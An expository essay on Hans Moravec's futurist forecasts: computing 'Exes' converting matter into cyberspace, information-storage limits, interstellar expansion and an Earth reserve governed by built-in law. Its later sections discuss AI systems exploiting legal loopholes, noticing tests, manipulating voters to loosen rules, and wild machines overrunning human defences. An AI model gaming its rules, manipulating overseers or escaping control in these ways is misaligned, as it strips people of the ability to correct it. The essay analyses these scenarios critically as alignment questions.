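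Exes grow in place by turning inert matter into computing elements, then shrinking those elements to fit in more of them and run them faster. In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) wrote that they also convert "limbs and sense organs". He modelled this process on the computer industry, where, by his estimate, miniaturisation had already made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators.

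Moravec did not claim to know how far the process could go, because physicists had not yet found the exact rules that govern matter and space. Once Exes had those rules, he suggested, they might build structures that are to ordinary particles what a knitted sweater is to a tangle of yarn. In 1995 he also wondered whether they might build with travelling waves or the grain of spacetime instead of particles, but he left that sentence out of the 1997 paper.

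Exes also improve their programs to get more done with the same hardware. In the 1999 book this becomes very speculative. Moravec's *Image supplement for ROBOT* lists the diagrams for the chapter on the cyberspace, including time loops, a "fixed point" finder and a chess solver. In general, such a device would send a computer's output back in time as its own input. The program changes any wrong answer and leaves a right answer alone. Because history has to be consistent, only a right answer can be in the loop, so the computer finds it without searching. Nobody knows whether physics allows such loops, but the rest of Moravec's mechanism doesn't need them.

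Every improvement makes an Ex better at finding the next one, so the change speeds up. The Exes' old bodies connect and become shared hardware, and their minds become software that can move between them. An Ex no longer has a physical boundary to defend. It keeps its identity through the information it exchanges, and it can share parts of itself with others temporarily or permanently. Moravec told Platt that an outside observer would see a warm glow and almost no objects large enough for a person to see.

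### Does competition have to favour thinking?

Moravec's argument works only if computation is the best use for practically all of an Ex's matter. But an Ex also has to collect energy, get rid of heat, keep some spare material and stop its neighbours from taking its resources by force. It can give up these other uses of matter only if thinking can replace them.

Suppose an Ex has a mass M. It uses c of this for computing and the rest for defence and reserves, and each kilogram of computer has a power p. If thought is a replacement for armour, the Ex's strength might be

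strength = p × c + (M − c).

As soon as better technology pushes p above 1, the Ex should turn everything it has into computers. But perhaps brains are useless without armour, and armour without brains. In that case a more suitable formula would be

strength = (p × c)^α × (M − c)^(1 − α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much thinking matters. The Ex is now strongest when c = αM, whatever the value of p. If its computers become a thousand times better, it becomes much more powerful, but it has no reason to melt down another gram of armour.

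Moravec was clearly thinking of the first case. He told Blair that the cyberspace would be "so smart that it won't need physical action at all". This is partly plausible, because a clever enough Ex might foresee an attack and talk the attacker out of it. Yet he also expected interior Exes to take territory by force, which is hard to resist with thought alone. The history of computers fits the second case better, since chips have improved enormously but a data centre still needs power lines, cooling equipment and a locked door.

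This objection may not weaken Moravec's account very much. If α is 0.9, nine-tenths of the matter still ends up as computers, and the result is still a cyberspace. He would have to give up only the stronger claim that every bit of activity becomes a meaningful computation.

Moravec would have a harder time explaining why Exes wouldn't save their energy. Computing can take less energy in the cold, and the universe is cooling, so a patient Ex could eventually get more thought out of its energy by storing it now and using it much later. Moravec would presumably answer that a neighbour who thinks now will outwit the one who waits and take its store. That is true if stores are easy to steal, but if they are easy to guard, competition could fill the universe with well-defended stores of unused energy, at least for the first few billion years.

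### Why would the second wave be faster?

In Moravec's 1992 account, the frontier became a smaller part of the whole, and the settled region gradually "urbanized". By 1995 he thought the cyberspace would become so much more effective than physical bodies that it would take over even at the frontier. He therefore added a second, faster wave of conversion that would overtake the robots, and the whole would become a "bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed".

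He didn't explain why the new wave would be faster, though it is possible to construct a reason. Settlers who travel from star to star spend part of their time flying and part of it building the next ship. If the stars are a distance d apart, the ships have a speed u and the building takes a time T, the frontier advances at

v = d / (d/u + T).

If stars are five light years apart, ships travel at half the speed of light and building takes a century at each stop, the frontier moves at about 4.5 per cent of the speed of light. If better minds can cut the building time to one year, the same ships advance it at 45 per cent. The cyberspace also has an advantage in territory that robots have already settled, because its minds can travel there as signals. They need only receivers, which the first wave has probably built already. A cyberspace could therefore catch up with a slow frontier quite quickly.

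Getting past the frontier is much harder. There are no receivers on the other side, so something solid has to arrive first. The cyberspace might design a faster ship, but it could also radio the design to the pioneers, or a pioneer could buy it. Then the frontier would speed up and nothing would overtake it. If the pioneers are already travelling at close to the speed of light, a second wave could hardly go faster. Pioneers also have little time for deep thought. If one stops to turn a planet into an exquisite computer, it loses the next planet to a rival that builds a launcher and moves on. The race favors whatever machine arrives first, provided it can hold its territory until help comes.

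Moravec's own premises therefore lead more naturally to a thin layer of fast, fairly simple machines with the cyberspace close behind them. He sometimes described it this way. In the same year as the two-wave essay, he told Platt to expect a "sphere of cyberspace with a robot shell". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a web page about *Robot*, he describes the robots sweeping into space in a "colonizing wave" and then disappearing in a wake of "increasingly pure thinking stuff". For a planet in the path of the expansion, the two versions differ very little, because in both of them machines arrive and the planet becomes part of a computer not long afterwards.

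In 1997 Moravec repeated the two-wave passage almost word for word, but he replaced "Exes" with "robots" throughout, so he did not have to explain the term to a new audience. The change also hid the distinction between the machines that obey human law and the ones that have escaped it, and one sentence now described robots defending Earth from "unpredictable robots". Moravec brought the Exes back in his 1999 book. They appear in the fifth chapter, which has the same title as the 1993 essay, and the cyberspace follows in the sixth.

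### Making a living in the cyberspace

Moravec imagined something like a free market, in which every mind in the cyberspace has to pay for the memory it exists in and the computing time it uses to think. Some minds do the equivalent of construction work, turning undeveloped matter into cyberspace or improving the parts that already exist. Others solve problems in physics and engineering that lead to better computers, or write programs that their customers add to their own minds. Agents find opportunities and negotiate deals for a commission, and banks store computing space and lend it out. Artists produce no resources, but their work appeals to the peculiar tastes of certain buyers. A mind that can't cover its costs shrinks until it disappears or merges with another. Moravec thought the closest existing parallel was the way corporations grow, split and combine.

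This is more orderly than the pond of the early Exes. Trade requires property, which someone must protect unless the Exes generally leave each other's things alone. Moravec doesn't describe how they stop eating their neighbours and start paying them rent.

He used this economy to ask whether an uploaded human could make an independent living there. He thought most could not, because human minds need bodies. After about twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, floating in the dark in water at body temperature, a person begins to hallucinate, because the brain keeps searching for a signal and becomes less critical of what it finds. To stay sane, an uploaded human would therefore need at least a simulated body in a simulated place. A chess program needs neither, because it works directly with a compact mathematical description of the game, which doesn't include the look of a wooden pawn or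 a nervous opponent.

Moravec compares a human mind in the cyberspace to a deep-sea diver plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. The simulation would have to present other programs to the human as something familiar, perhaps animals or demons. Data might appear as books or treasure chests, and payments as gold coins. The human's brain would then have to turn these pictures back into abstract ideas to think about them. The AIs would skip both steps. The human would also need more storage, since Moravec allowed a thousand times as much for a body and its surroundings as for the mind alone.

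*The Senses Have No Future*, written for a congress in Bonn in February 1997, extends this argument to people who have not yet been uploaded. Senses evolved in a wild world, where they helped our ancestors notice brief opportunities and dangers. Moravec thought they were turning into liabilities that need entertainment, now that the world is tamer and we mostly exchange information. He asked his audience to imagine reading a computer screen with artificial eyes and an artificial visual cortex. The computer turns a message into a picture, and the eyes and cortex turn the picture back into a message. It would be simpler to put the message straight into the part of the brain that thinks about it.

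Moravec expected uploaded humans to economise in the same way. They would begin by merging the program that draws the simulated world with the part of the mind that interprets it. The world would still seem to contain colours, smells and faces, but the computer would supply only the details that somebody noticed. If that was not enough to compete, they could buy programs from the AIs to replace some of their inner mental processes. After many such replacements, their thinking would retain no trace of the original body. Moravec expected the resulting mind to be wonderfully clear and "hardly human".

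Moravec became surer of this over time. In 1992 he wrote that humans might feel "a great economic incentive" to make the changes. In 1995 he wrote that most of them "will be compelled" to. Both versions left a small niche for humans who could sell "human-flavored art".

The first step might be enough for many people. We already notice very little of what is in front of us, so a person whose surroundings contained only the parts they noticed wouldn't obviously be less human. Yet this step could remove most of the thousandfold storage overhead. Only the second step, replacing the way a person thinks, turns the human into something else. Moravec therefore has to assume that competition is fierce enough to ruin a mind that has taken only the first step.

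The competition could well be that fierce. Economists have long pointed out that a person who is worse than others at every job can still gain from trading with them, but that gain is not always enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry arrived, but most could no longer earn the price of their feed. In the cyberspace, AIs bidding for memory would push its price towards what the most productive of them could earn with it, and a human would have to pay that price too.

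An ex-human who owned some matter outright would be better off, because they wouldn't have to pay rent. They could keep a simulated body and a slow, old-fashioned mind for as long as the energy lasted, provided that faster and cleverer neighbours respected their property.

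## How much mind matter could hold: Moravec's numbers

Moravec estimated the capacity of a cyberspace in two ways. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he imagined a memory made of ordinary atoms. In the draft of his cancelled book, which Blair excerpted, he started from the most information physics allows in a given space, and he repeated those figures in *The Senses Have No Future* (1997). For a lump of matter the size of a human body, the second estimate is about 10¹⁹ times as large as the first. It is also much harder to believe, but his forecast doesn't depend on it.

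### Cities made of atoms

In the 1992 talk, Moravec put a human brain at less than 10¹⁵ bits. A simulated body and its surroundings take a thousand times as much, so a person needs 10¹⁸ bits and a city of a million people needs 10²⁴. He counted about 10⁵⁶ atoms in the solar system and supposed that it takes 100 of them to hold one bit. The solar system then has room for

10⁵⁶ atoms ÷ 100 atoms per bit ÷ 10²⁴ bits per city = 10³⁰ cities.

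Moravec counted 10²² stars in the visible universe, with 10¹¹ stars in each of 10¹¹ galaxies. Multiplying his number of cities per star by 10¹¹ gave him 10⁴¹ cities per galaxy. Multiplying again by 10¹¹ galaxies should have given him 10⁵² cities for the visible universe, but he printed 10⁵¹.

His atom count is also about ten times too low, since the sun alone has nearly 10⁵⁷ atoms. But those are mostly hydrogen and helium, and the Exes might prefer to leave the sun burning. The planets have about a thousandth of the sun's mass and would hold roughly 10²⁸ cities. Even if a brain needed a hundred thousand times the storage Moravec allowed, the planets would still hold more cities than the visible universe has stars.

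Moravec's assumption of a hundred atoms per bit was cautious. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on spreading through the universe, report that biologists had already stored about five million bits in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. DNA has about 6 × 10²² atoms per gram, so this is almost exactly Moravec's density. They also describe a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom stand for 0 and 1. It would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram, so storing one of Moravec's cities would take 20 grams.

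Running all these people would be harder than storing them. The 10³⁰ cities have 10³⁶ inhabitants, and at Moravec's later figure of 100 million MIPS per brain they need 10⁵⁰ instructions a second. Moravec already uses the sun's atoms for memory. If each instruction erased one bit at room temperature, using the minimum energy from his 1978 essay, the total power needed would be about 3 × 10²⁹ watts, or 750 times the sun's output.

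Reversible computing could get around this. Lloyd (2000) explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that only steps that lose information have to use up energy, and that a computer can in principle do any calculation without such steps. Such a reversible computer would still use energy to correct its errors. Moravec seems to have expected something of the kind, because he described the mature cyberspace as "minimum-energy quantum transactions of computation". Without reversible computers, most of the inhabitants would have to run very slowly or take turns.

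### The Bekenstein bound

Moravec's larger estimate comes from the physics of black holes. In the early 1970s John Wheeler gave his doctoral student Jacob Bekenstein a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements an object could have while looking the same, so it also measures how much information the object could hold. In the puzzle, which Bekenstein recounts in *The Limits of Information* (2000), someone mixes hot tea with cold water, creating entropy, and drops the mixture into a black hole. The entropy is gone, and nobody outside can recover it.

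Bekenstein answered that a black hole has its own entropy, proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. When the tea falls in, the horizon grows, and the added entropy makes up for the loss.

That works only if the tea doesn't contain too much entropy to begin with. As Raphael Bousso explains in a review, *The holographic principle*, the horizon's growth depends essentially on the added mass, however much entropy comes with it. If a small, light object could hold unlimited information, dropping it in would break the second law after all. In 1981 Bekenstein therefore proposed a limit, now called the Bekenstein bound:

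I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2).

Here I is the information in bits, R is the radius of the smallest sphere that fits round the object, E is its total energy, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The energy includes the energy of the object's mass, mc². Putting that in gives a simpler rule:

I ≤ 2.6 × 10⁴³ × mass in kilograms × radius in metres.

A hydrogen atom has a mass of 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms and a radius of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, so its limit is about 4 million bits. A person who weighs 70 kilograms fits in a sphere with a radius of 0.9 metres, which gives 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits. Moravec rounded these to a million and 10⁴⁵. He worked out that the bits of one human body could hold "a quadrillion individuals each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind". (A quadrillion is 10¹⁵, and so is a human mind in bits, so the three factors multiply to 10⁴⁵.)

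### Why a bound is not a design

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a memory can hold, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one that comes close to that limit. The physicist Frank Tipler, who gets the same figure for hydrogen in *Genesis*, points out that a real hydrogen atom typically holds far less than one bit.

Moravec suggested that one might store more information by turning an atom's mass into photons, the particles of light, and storing a bit in each. The same mass makes more photons if each has less energy, but lower-energy photons have longer wavelengths and need more room. This helps explain why the bound rises with radius as well as mass.

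Photons with the same wavelength in the same small space can be identical. A million identical photons store only about twenty bits, enough to record how many there are, because they can't be told apart. Storing roughly one bit per photon takes shorter wavelengths, which can form many different patterns in the same space, but those photons require more energy.

Lloyd's calculation takes this into account. He calculated that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could store 2 × 10³¹ bits if all its mass became radiation. The Bekenstein bound for the same mass and volume is about 75 billion times higher. In Lloyd's formula, storage is proportional to E^(3/4) × V^(1/4), where E is the energy and V is the volume, so 70 kilograms in 70 litres would store 70 times as much as his computer. The table compares the possibilities for that much matter.

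| Way of storing data in 70 kg of matter | Bits | People, at 10¹⁸ bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms per bit (Moravec, 1992) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 70 million |
| One atom per bit | 7 × 10²⁷ | 7 billion |
| All mass turned into radiation (Lloyd) | 1.5 × 10³³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bekenstein bound (Moravec, 1997) | 10⁴⁵ | 10²⁷ |

Lloyd, too, calculated a limit without offering a design for reaching it. His computer's memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which he compared to "a little piece of the Big Bang". At full speed, correcting its errors alone would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun's total output. He thought one bit per atom was a more realistic goal and saw no physical reason why it couldn't be reached.

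Black holes reach the Bekenstein bound, but they make poor memories. A kilogram squeezed into a black hole would have a radius of only 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, so it would hold just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, enough for fewer than forty brains by Moravec's estimate. It would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A kilogram of diamond could store over a billion times as much and would last longer.

Moravec also applied Bekenstein's bound to objects as large as the visible universe, for which he gave 10¹²² bits. Bekenstein had argued for the bound only where gravity is weak and space is nearly flat, and *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) reports that it fails for some gravitationally unstable systems. The universe as a whole doesn't meet Bekenstein's conditions, so there is little support for the 10¹²² figure.

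Physicists are still working out what the bound limits. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) call the idea that it limits information in general "folklore rather than established fact". The version that Horacio Casini proved is about how well someone confined to a region can tell its contents from empty space. Hayden and Wang studied messages sent to a receiver who can reach only part of space. The bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but it held for zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource, only if the sender was restricted too. Moravec was counting ordinary bits, so the result somewhat supports his use of the bound as a ceiling.

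### Why space seems larger to a faster mind

As minds speed up, the distances between them seem to grow, because light doesn't speed up too. To a mind that runs s times faster than ours, a message over a distance d seems to take

s × d / c.

Moravec imagined a mind that fits a year of thinking into one second, a speedup s of about 32 million. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so a message there would take 1.3 subjective years, and the reply would take as long again. A message to the nearest star would take 134 million subjective years.

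Physics seems to allow such speeds. Lloyd estimated that a bit stored in ordinary matter could change 10¹⁵ times a second, while Moravec had assumed a thousand changes a second for a neuron. Lloyd's maximum for a kilogram is far higher, at 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers this to about 10⁴⁷ if the computer does many things at once and 10⁴² if it does one thing at a time, but both figures are still well above what Moravec's estimate requires.

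The same arithmetic limits how large a fast mind can be. Suppose a signal has to cross the mind within a tenth of a second of the mind's own time. For a mind that experiences a year every second, that is about three billionths of a second, in which light travels only a metre. A mind as wide as the Earth could run only about twice as fast as a human one. A planet's storage could therefore support many small, fast minds or one large, slow one.

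Moravec concluded that more efficient computing would, in effect, "expand the universe". That is reasonable for storage and distance, but less so for time. Thinking a million times faster doesn't give a mind more thoughts in total unless each thought takes less energy, because the mind would otherwise use up its energy a million times sooner.

### How much warning would a planet get?

In 1997 Moravec wrote that the bubble of cyberspace would travel "as fast as any warning message". Nothing with mass can do quite that. If the edge moves at a speed v, a planet at a distance D sees the expansion begin after D/c and meets it after D/v. The warning it gets is

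D/v − D/c = (D/c) × (c/v − 1).

For a world 100 light years away, this interval is 100 years if the edge moves at half the speed of light, 25 years at 0.8 of light speed, about one year at 0.99 and five weeks at 0.999. The interval grows in proportion to distance, so even at 0.99 the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would have about 25,000 years.

Cutting the warning from 25 years to one means raising the speed from 0.8 to 0.99 of light speed, which takes about nine times as much energy per kilogram. The kinetic energy of each kilogram rises from two-thirds of mc² to about six times mc².

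A planet can use the warning only if the approaching civilisation does something visible. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that an expanding civilisation could stay hidden by delaying visible projects in each galaxy until their light could no longer get ahead of the civilisation's spread. This requires patience and a common plan. Moravec's Exes compete to turn whatever they hold into computers, so they would probably be seen.

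### Launching the probes

Moravec never worked out how to move machinery at these speeds, but Armstrong and Sandberg did, to show how easily aliens could have reached us. They assumed a self-copying machine of 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence. A fixed launcher would accelerate it, and it would carry a rocket only for stopping at the other end. The table shows their three designs. The last column gives how long a swarm of solar collectors around the sun would take to gather the energy for all the launches.

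| Braking rocket | Launch speed (% of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Time to gather energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion design. Building the swarm would require dismantling Mercury, which Armstrong and Sandberg thought self-copying machines could do in about 31 years.

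The six-hour estimate assumes a 30-gram machine. With a 500-tonne machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg took as an upper limit, it becomes 11,400 years. That is still a short time for a project on this scale, but the project would no longer be a casual one. They considered dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so their plan sends forty probes to each galaxy to get one through. If intergalactic space had ten times as much large dust as they assumed, even leaving our own small group of galaxies would be difficult.

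Armstrong and Sandberg's expansion also differs from Moravec's land rush. They would send probes straight to every galaxy they could reach, so as few as two steps might separate the home civilisation from its furthest colony. They noted that this leaves selection few generations to favour haste and gives whoever launches the probes a better chance of controlling them. If so, the competition that drives Moravec's forecast might end before the expansion left our galaxy.

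### What the accelerating universe puts out of reach

Moravec made both his estimates before the 1998 discovery that cosmic expansion is speeding up. The space between distant galaxies now grows so fast that a light signal leaving Earth today will never reach some of them. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. We can see matter that is now up to 46.4 billion light years away, so less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in view, about 20 billion, are still within reach. Roughly three of these move out of reach each year.

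A ship travelling at a steady fraction f of light speed can go f times as far as light and reach f³ of the volume, which is about half the volume at 0.8 of light speed and a thousandth at 0.1. Holding a steady speed requires thrust, because cosmic expansion slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes coast, so they reach about 7.6 billion light years, while a ship that held the same speed would reach about 13 billion. The probes could go farther by stopping to relaunch every so often, so the longest journeys would again look something like Moravec's step-by-step frontier.

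With 20 billion galaxies, Moravec's other factors give 2 × 10⁵¹ cities within reach, which is closer to his misprinted 10⁵¹ than to the product he meant to write. All these limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that some other kinds of dark energy would remove the limit on the number of reachable galaxies, while others would eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart.

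The universe's accelerating expansion also rules out Moravec's hope that all of it might become one thinking entity. A ship can get a message home only from within about 8.2 billion light years, a region with some 2 billion galaxies. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years even the groups of galaxies within this region will each be isolated, including our local group of 55.

Ord also estimates that in 500 billion years, when the universe is colder, the same energy could support a trillion times as much computation as now, if anyone can build hardware that works at such temperatures. A billion galaxies that had to pool their results before losing contact might then compute no more than a single galaxy that waited for the universe to cool.

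## What happens to humans on Earth

In Moravec's plan, Earth becomes a reserve where biological humans live comfortably on the work of machines, while the Exes compete for the rest of the solar system. He set out this plan, which *Mind Children* lacked, in *The Age of Robots* (1993) and returned to it in the fifth chapter of *Robot*. In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec calls the machines that look after people "tame" and the ones beyond human control "wild". He thought people could get tame superintelligences to support and protect them "for a while", but that the future belonged to the wild ones.

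### Why people would need protecting

Moravec doubted that people could survive open competition with machines. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quotes Moravec's reason, given in *Robot*, in *Why the future doesn't need us*. When a land bridge joined North and South America, Moravec wrote, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, robots would do the same to people without attacking them. The robots' companies would bid against each other for matter, energy and space until the price was "beyond human reach", and people who couldn't afford to live would die out.

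The marsupials did better than this suggests. More than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, and one has spread as far north as Canada. A weaker competitor can survive if its rivals leave it enough to live on. But robot companies would compete for the land and energy people need to grow food, and they could pay more for both.

Moravec saw "some breathing room" for humans because no real market is completely free. He thought governments could use taxes to support people in style, "perhaps for a long while".

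### A pension from birth

In 1993 Moravec began by imagining an economy in which robots run the farms and factories, and people make a living by entertaining each other. People buy food from the factories, but efficient robots don't buy theatre tickets, so the money people spend never returns to them. In the extreme case, the robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

Shareholders would still receive and spend dividends, which would keep some money moving. But this arrangement would also create a small class of hereditary owners whom everyone else worked to please, and Moravec expected the majority to vote for something better. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should own stock in trusts that held automated industries. Moravec thought the United States could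 reach a similar result through social security, its public pension system, which would soon need money from general taxes anyway because there would be too few workers for each pensioner. Governments could tax the robot companies to fund the pensions and keep lowering the retirement age until people received them from birth.

Moravec told Blair that he had come to accept redistribution "despite my free-market reflexes", because he saw no point in paying people to work harder when even the best of them could not compete with the machines.

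Moravec modeled the retired society on the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do most of the work that robots would do. Citizens get free health care and education, and most seem content without achieving anything remarkable. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of *Robot*, adds Moravec's evidence from prehistory, when villagers typically worked only two to four hours a day. On this view, people are well suited to leisure, and steady work is the aberration. Moravec expected big cities to lose their purpose and people to scatter into "tribes" that share an interest or way of life. Some would imitate the past, as the Amish do, and others would become stranger than anything we know.

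The Gulf states are decent evidence that people can be happy without needing to work, but weak evidence that they would stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves. The foreign workers there are no cleverer than the citizens, and the citizens can deport them.

The pension feeds people and also gives them some control over how the machines develop. Moravec expected taxes to be a company's largest expense and human customers to be its main source of income. Suppose a hundred companies each pay 10 units of tax, giving people 1,000 units to spend. A company that earns 12 units from them grows, and one that earns only 8 shrinks. Competition between tame machines therefore favours those that sell what people want, whereas competition in space favours those that capture the most matter and energy.

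It might seem that the pension would have to grow impossibly fast to keep up with prices, but a simple model suggests otherwise. Let Y be the output of the robot economy, t the fraction of it that governments tax and pay out as pensions, and s the fraction that goes on renting scarce resources such as land. If people spent their whole pension on those resources, they could rent a share of

tY / sY = t / s.

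If taxes were 5 per cent of output and rents were 20 per cent, the tax revenue would let people rent a quarter of the resources, whether the economy was as large as today's or a million times larger. A pension fixed in dollars would soon be worthless, but one fixed as a share of output would keep its value for as long as both percentages stayed the same.

Keeping the tax rate up would be harder. Moravec expected companies to leave any tribe that taxed them too heavily, and he thought poorer countries could attract industry by charging less. The first country to do this would benefit, but its neighbours would then have a reason to cut their own taxes, and the tax rate could fall a long way. Moravec told Blair that international rules could require robot companies to pay taxes to the people wherever they settled. To stop countries from undercutting each other, the rules would also have to set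 a minimum rate.

### Laws built into the machines

In Moravec's vision, only humans can vote, which he described as one of the few advantages they would still have. He had "few qualms" about keeping superior minds in bondage. Enslaving people takes force, he reasoned, but engineers can build robots that enjoy serving, much as evolution produced worker ants. Voters would spend most of their political effort making sure the robot companies kept paying for their retirement.

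Voters could punish a company that misbehaved, since the law already allows courts to fine or dissolve a corporation. If the company resisted, they could hire other companies to use force against it. But Moravec thought it would be much safer to build the law into the machines. A robot company would have powerful reasoning and simulation modules to predict the results of its possible actions, and much simpler modules to score those results as good or bad. Because the scoring determines the company's goals, people could control a mind far cleverer than their own by writing only the simpler modules.

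The idea comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots had three built-in laws. They must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Moravec wanted a much more elaborate version, perhaps the whole of corporate law, with protections for human rights and weights to settle conflicts between rules. He expected companies built this way to be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

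The weights are difficult to choose. Suppose a plan would earn a profit P but break a rule, and the company scores it as

P − w,

where w is the penalty for breaking the rule. The company rejects the plan only if w is larger than P. A penalty worth a billion dollars prevents a crime that would earn a million, but not one that would earn ten billion, and these companies are supposed to become immensely rich. Making the penalty infinite solves this problem until two such rules conflict, and then the company has no way to choose between them.

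Moravec admitted that even companies with no wish to cheat might find "creative interpretations" of the law, so he allowed for a period of tuning. The problem could be serious because he expected robots to plan with theorem provers, programs that search for a sequence of steps guaranteed to reach a goal. Given enough time and an accurate description of the world, such a program would find a solution with whatever "generality, subtlety and deviousness is required". If the goal is to make money without breaking a rule, the program will search everything the rule doesn't forbid, including loopholes its writers missed. Tuning works only if people notice when a program exploits a loophole and can still correct it.

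The simple modules might not stay simple, either. Moravec predicted that even in second-generation robots, which he compared to mice, the programs that supply rewards and penalties would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". He wanted factories to test them in simulation first. It is hard to see how voters could run a similar test on a company that is cleverer than they are and might realise it is being tested.

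In 2026, Gwern wanted to ask Moravec whether built-in law still looked like "a plausible alignment scheme", a way to make AI systems want what their makers intend. According to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about an interview Moravec gave that year, he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people program for particular functions. Modern neural networks instead learn their abilities from data. He concluded that people have even less chance of constraining AI and will have to make way for it in any case. His 1993 design loses its main advantage, because a neural network has no separate module where a legislator could write the law. Developers can still train a network to follow rules, but they have to infer what it has learned from its behaviour.

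### Companies that police each other

Even with built-in law, an accident, an unexpected interaction between rules or a malicious person might produce a rogue company, so Moravec added "police" clauses. These would make lawful companies act together against an outlaw, first by refusing to do business with it and then by force if necessary. Antitrust clauses would make any company that grew too large split into competing parts, so that no outlaw could become stronger than all the others combined.

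The police clauses, which require companies to cooperate against a rogue, work best if companies fail for different reasons. Suppose each of a hundred companies has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning rogue. On average one will, and the other 99 can deal with it. But if all hundred share a legal code with the same loophole, they may all go wrong at once. The antitrust rules make companies compete but don't give them different laws. They also limit collusion, so the law would have to let companies ally against a real outlaw without letting them falsely accuse a law-abiding company.

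Platt raised a similar objection in his 1995 interview for Wired. Moravec was proposing a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and Platt thought the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people designed it, and that writing these laws would become the most important work humanity ever did. This seems to conflict with his remark to Platt that people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", because a few good designers could matter enormously if the outcome depends on careful design.

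A company could also get around the law by influencing lawmakers. Companies competing for pension money would build ever more accurate models of human psychology. Moravec expected them to steer people with small cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He told Platt that a fourth-generation robot would explain why something its owner wanted to do was a mistake, "because it loves you".

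Moravec discussed this mainly as a relationship between companies and customers, but the customers are also the voters. A company that can persuade people to buy almost anything can probably persuade them to cut its taxes or relax an inconvenient law, and they might believe the change was their own idea. A ban on political persuasion would help only if the law could distinguish it from advertising, education and friendly advice. Such persuasion seems a greater danger than a rogue company, because the police clauses apply to companies that break the law, and every company involved could be acting legally.

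### The exile rule

Built-in law does not bind people who turn themselves into machines, though they could become as powerful as any company. Moravec thought that a few such people might trample the planet, perhaps by accident. But he thought that if voters simply banned the change, some people would transform themselves secretly, and the authorities would discover them only after they had become dangerous.

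He proposed a compromise. People on Earth could improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up:

- their legal standing as a human being
- the protection of the corporate police
- their pension
- their vote
- the right to live on Earth.

In return, they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, and nobody on Earth would help them or interfere with them again.

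Moravec wanted the built-in laws to limit what companies could sell to people on Earth, so that they couldn't become just as dangerous without leaving. People with ordinary human abilities could do little damage in a world where robots served as guards, detectives, and doctors who could rebuild someone from fragments or a digital recording, but they could do much more if they could buy weapons designed by a superintelligence.

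Moravec also suggested that voters might let an emigrant leave a copy behind, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". This softens the choice between Earth and space, but the copy is content because its mind was edited. If that is acceptable for one person, a government could do the same to anyone who might cause trouble, and the exile rule would no longer offer much of a choice.

The rule is a sensible way to protect Earth in the short run, but in the long run it sends the people who most want to grow to the place where growth is least restricted. Moravec expected the frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy" because it had fewer restrictions and more competition. Even a large head start for Earth's defenders would soon be gone. Suppose the frontier economy starts at a millionth of the size of Earth's but doubles every year, while Earth's doubles every two years. They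 would be equal after about 40 years, and after 80 the frontier economy would be a million times larger.

### How the reserve ends

In 1993 Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence against threats from space, but by 1997 he had no confidence in it. *The Senses Have No Future* describes Earth's defenders as "conservative, somewhat backward" and says they will be helpless against a wave that "subverts their very substance". The cyberspace might keep them as simulations, defending a simulated Earth with simulated humans on it. Those humans would be survivors only if pattern identity is true.

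The reserve is therefore temporary, which is easy to miss in short accounts of *Robot*. In a Booklist review, Taylor (1998) describes the Exes leaving an Earth "preserved as a nature refuge". *The Futurist* reported in *Robots* that people might live like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. Both comparisons fit the middle of Moravec's story, but the reserve lasts only while someone stronger than its inhabitants protects it.

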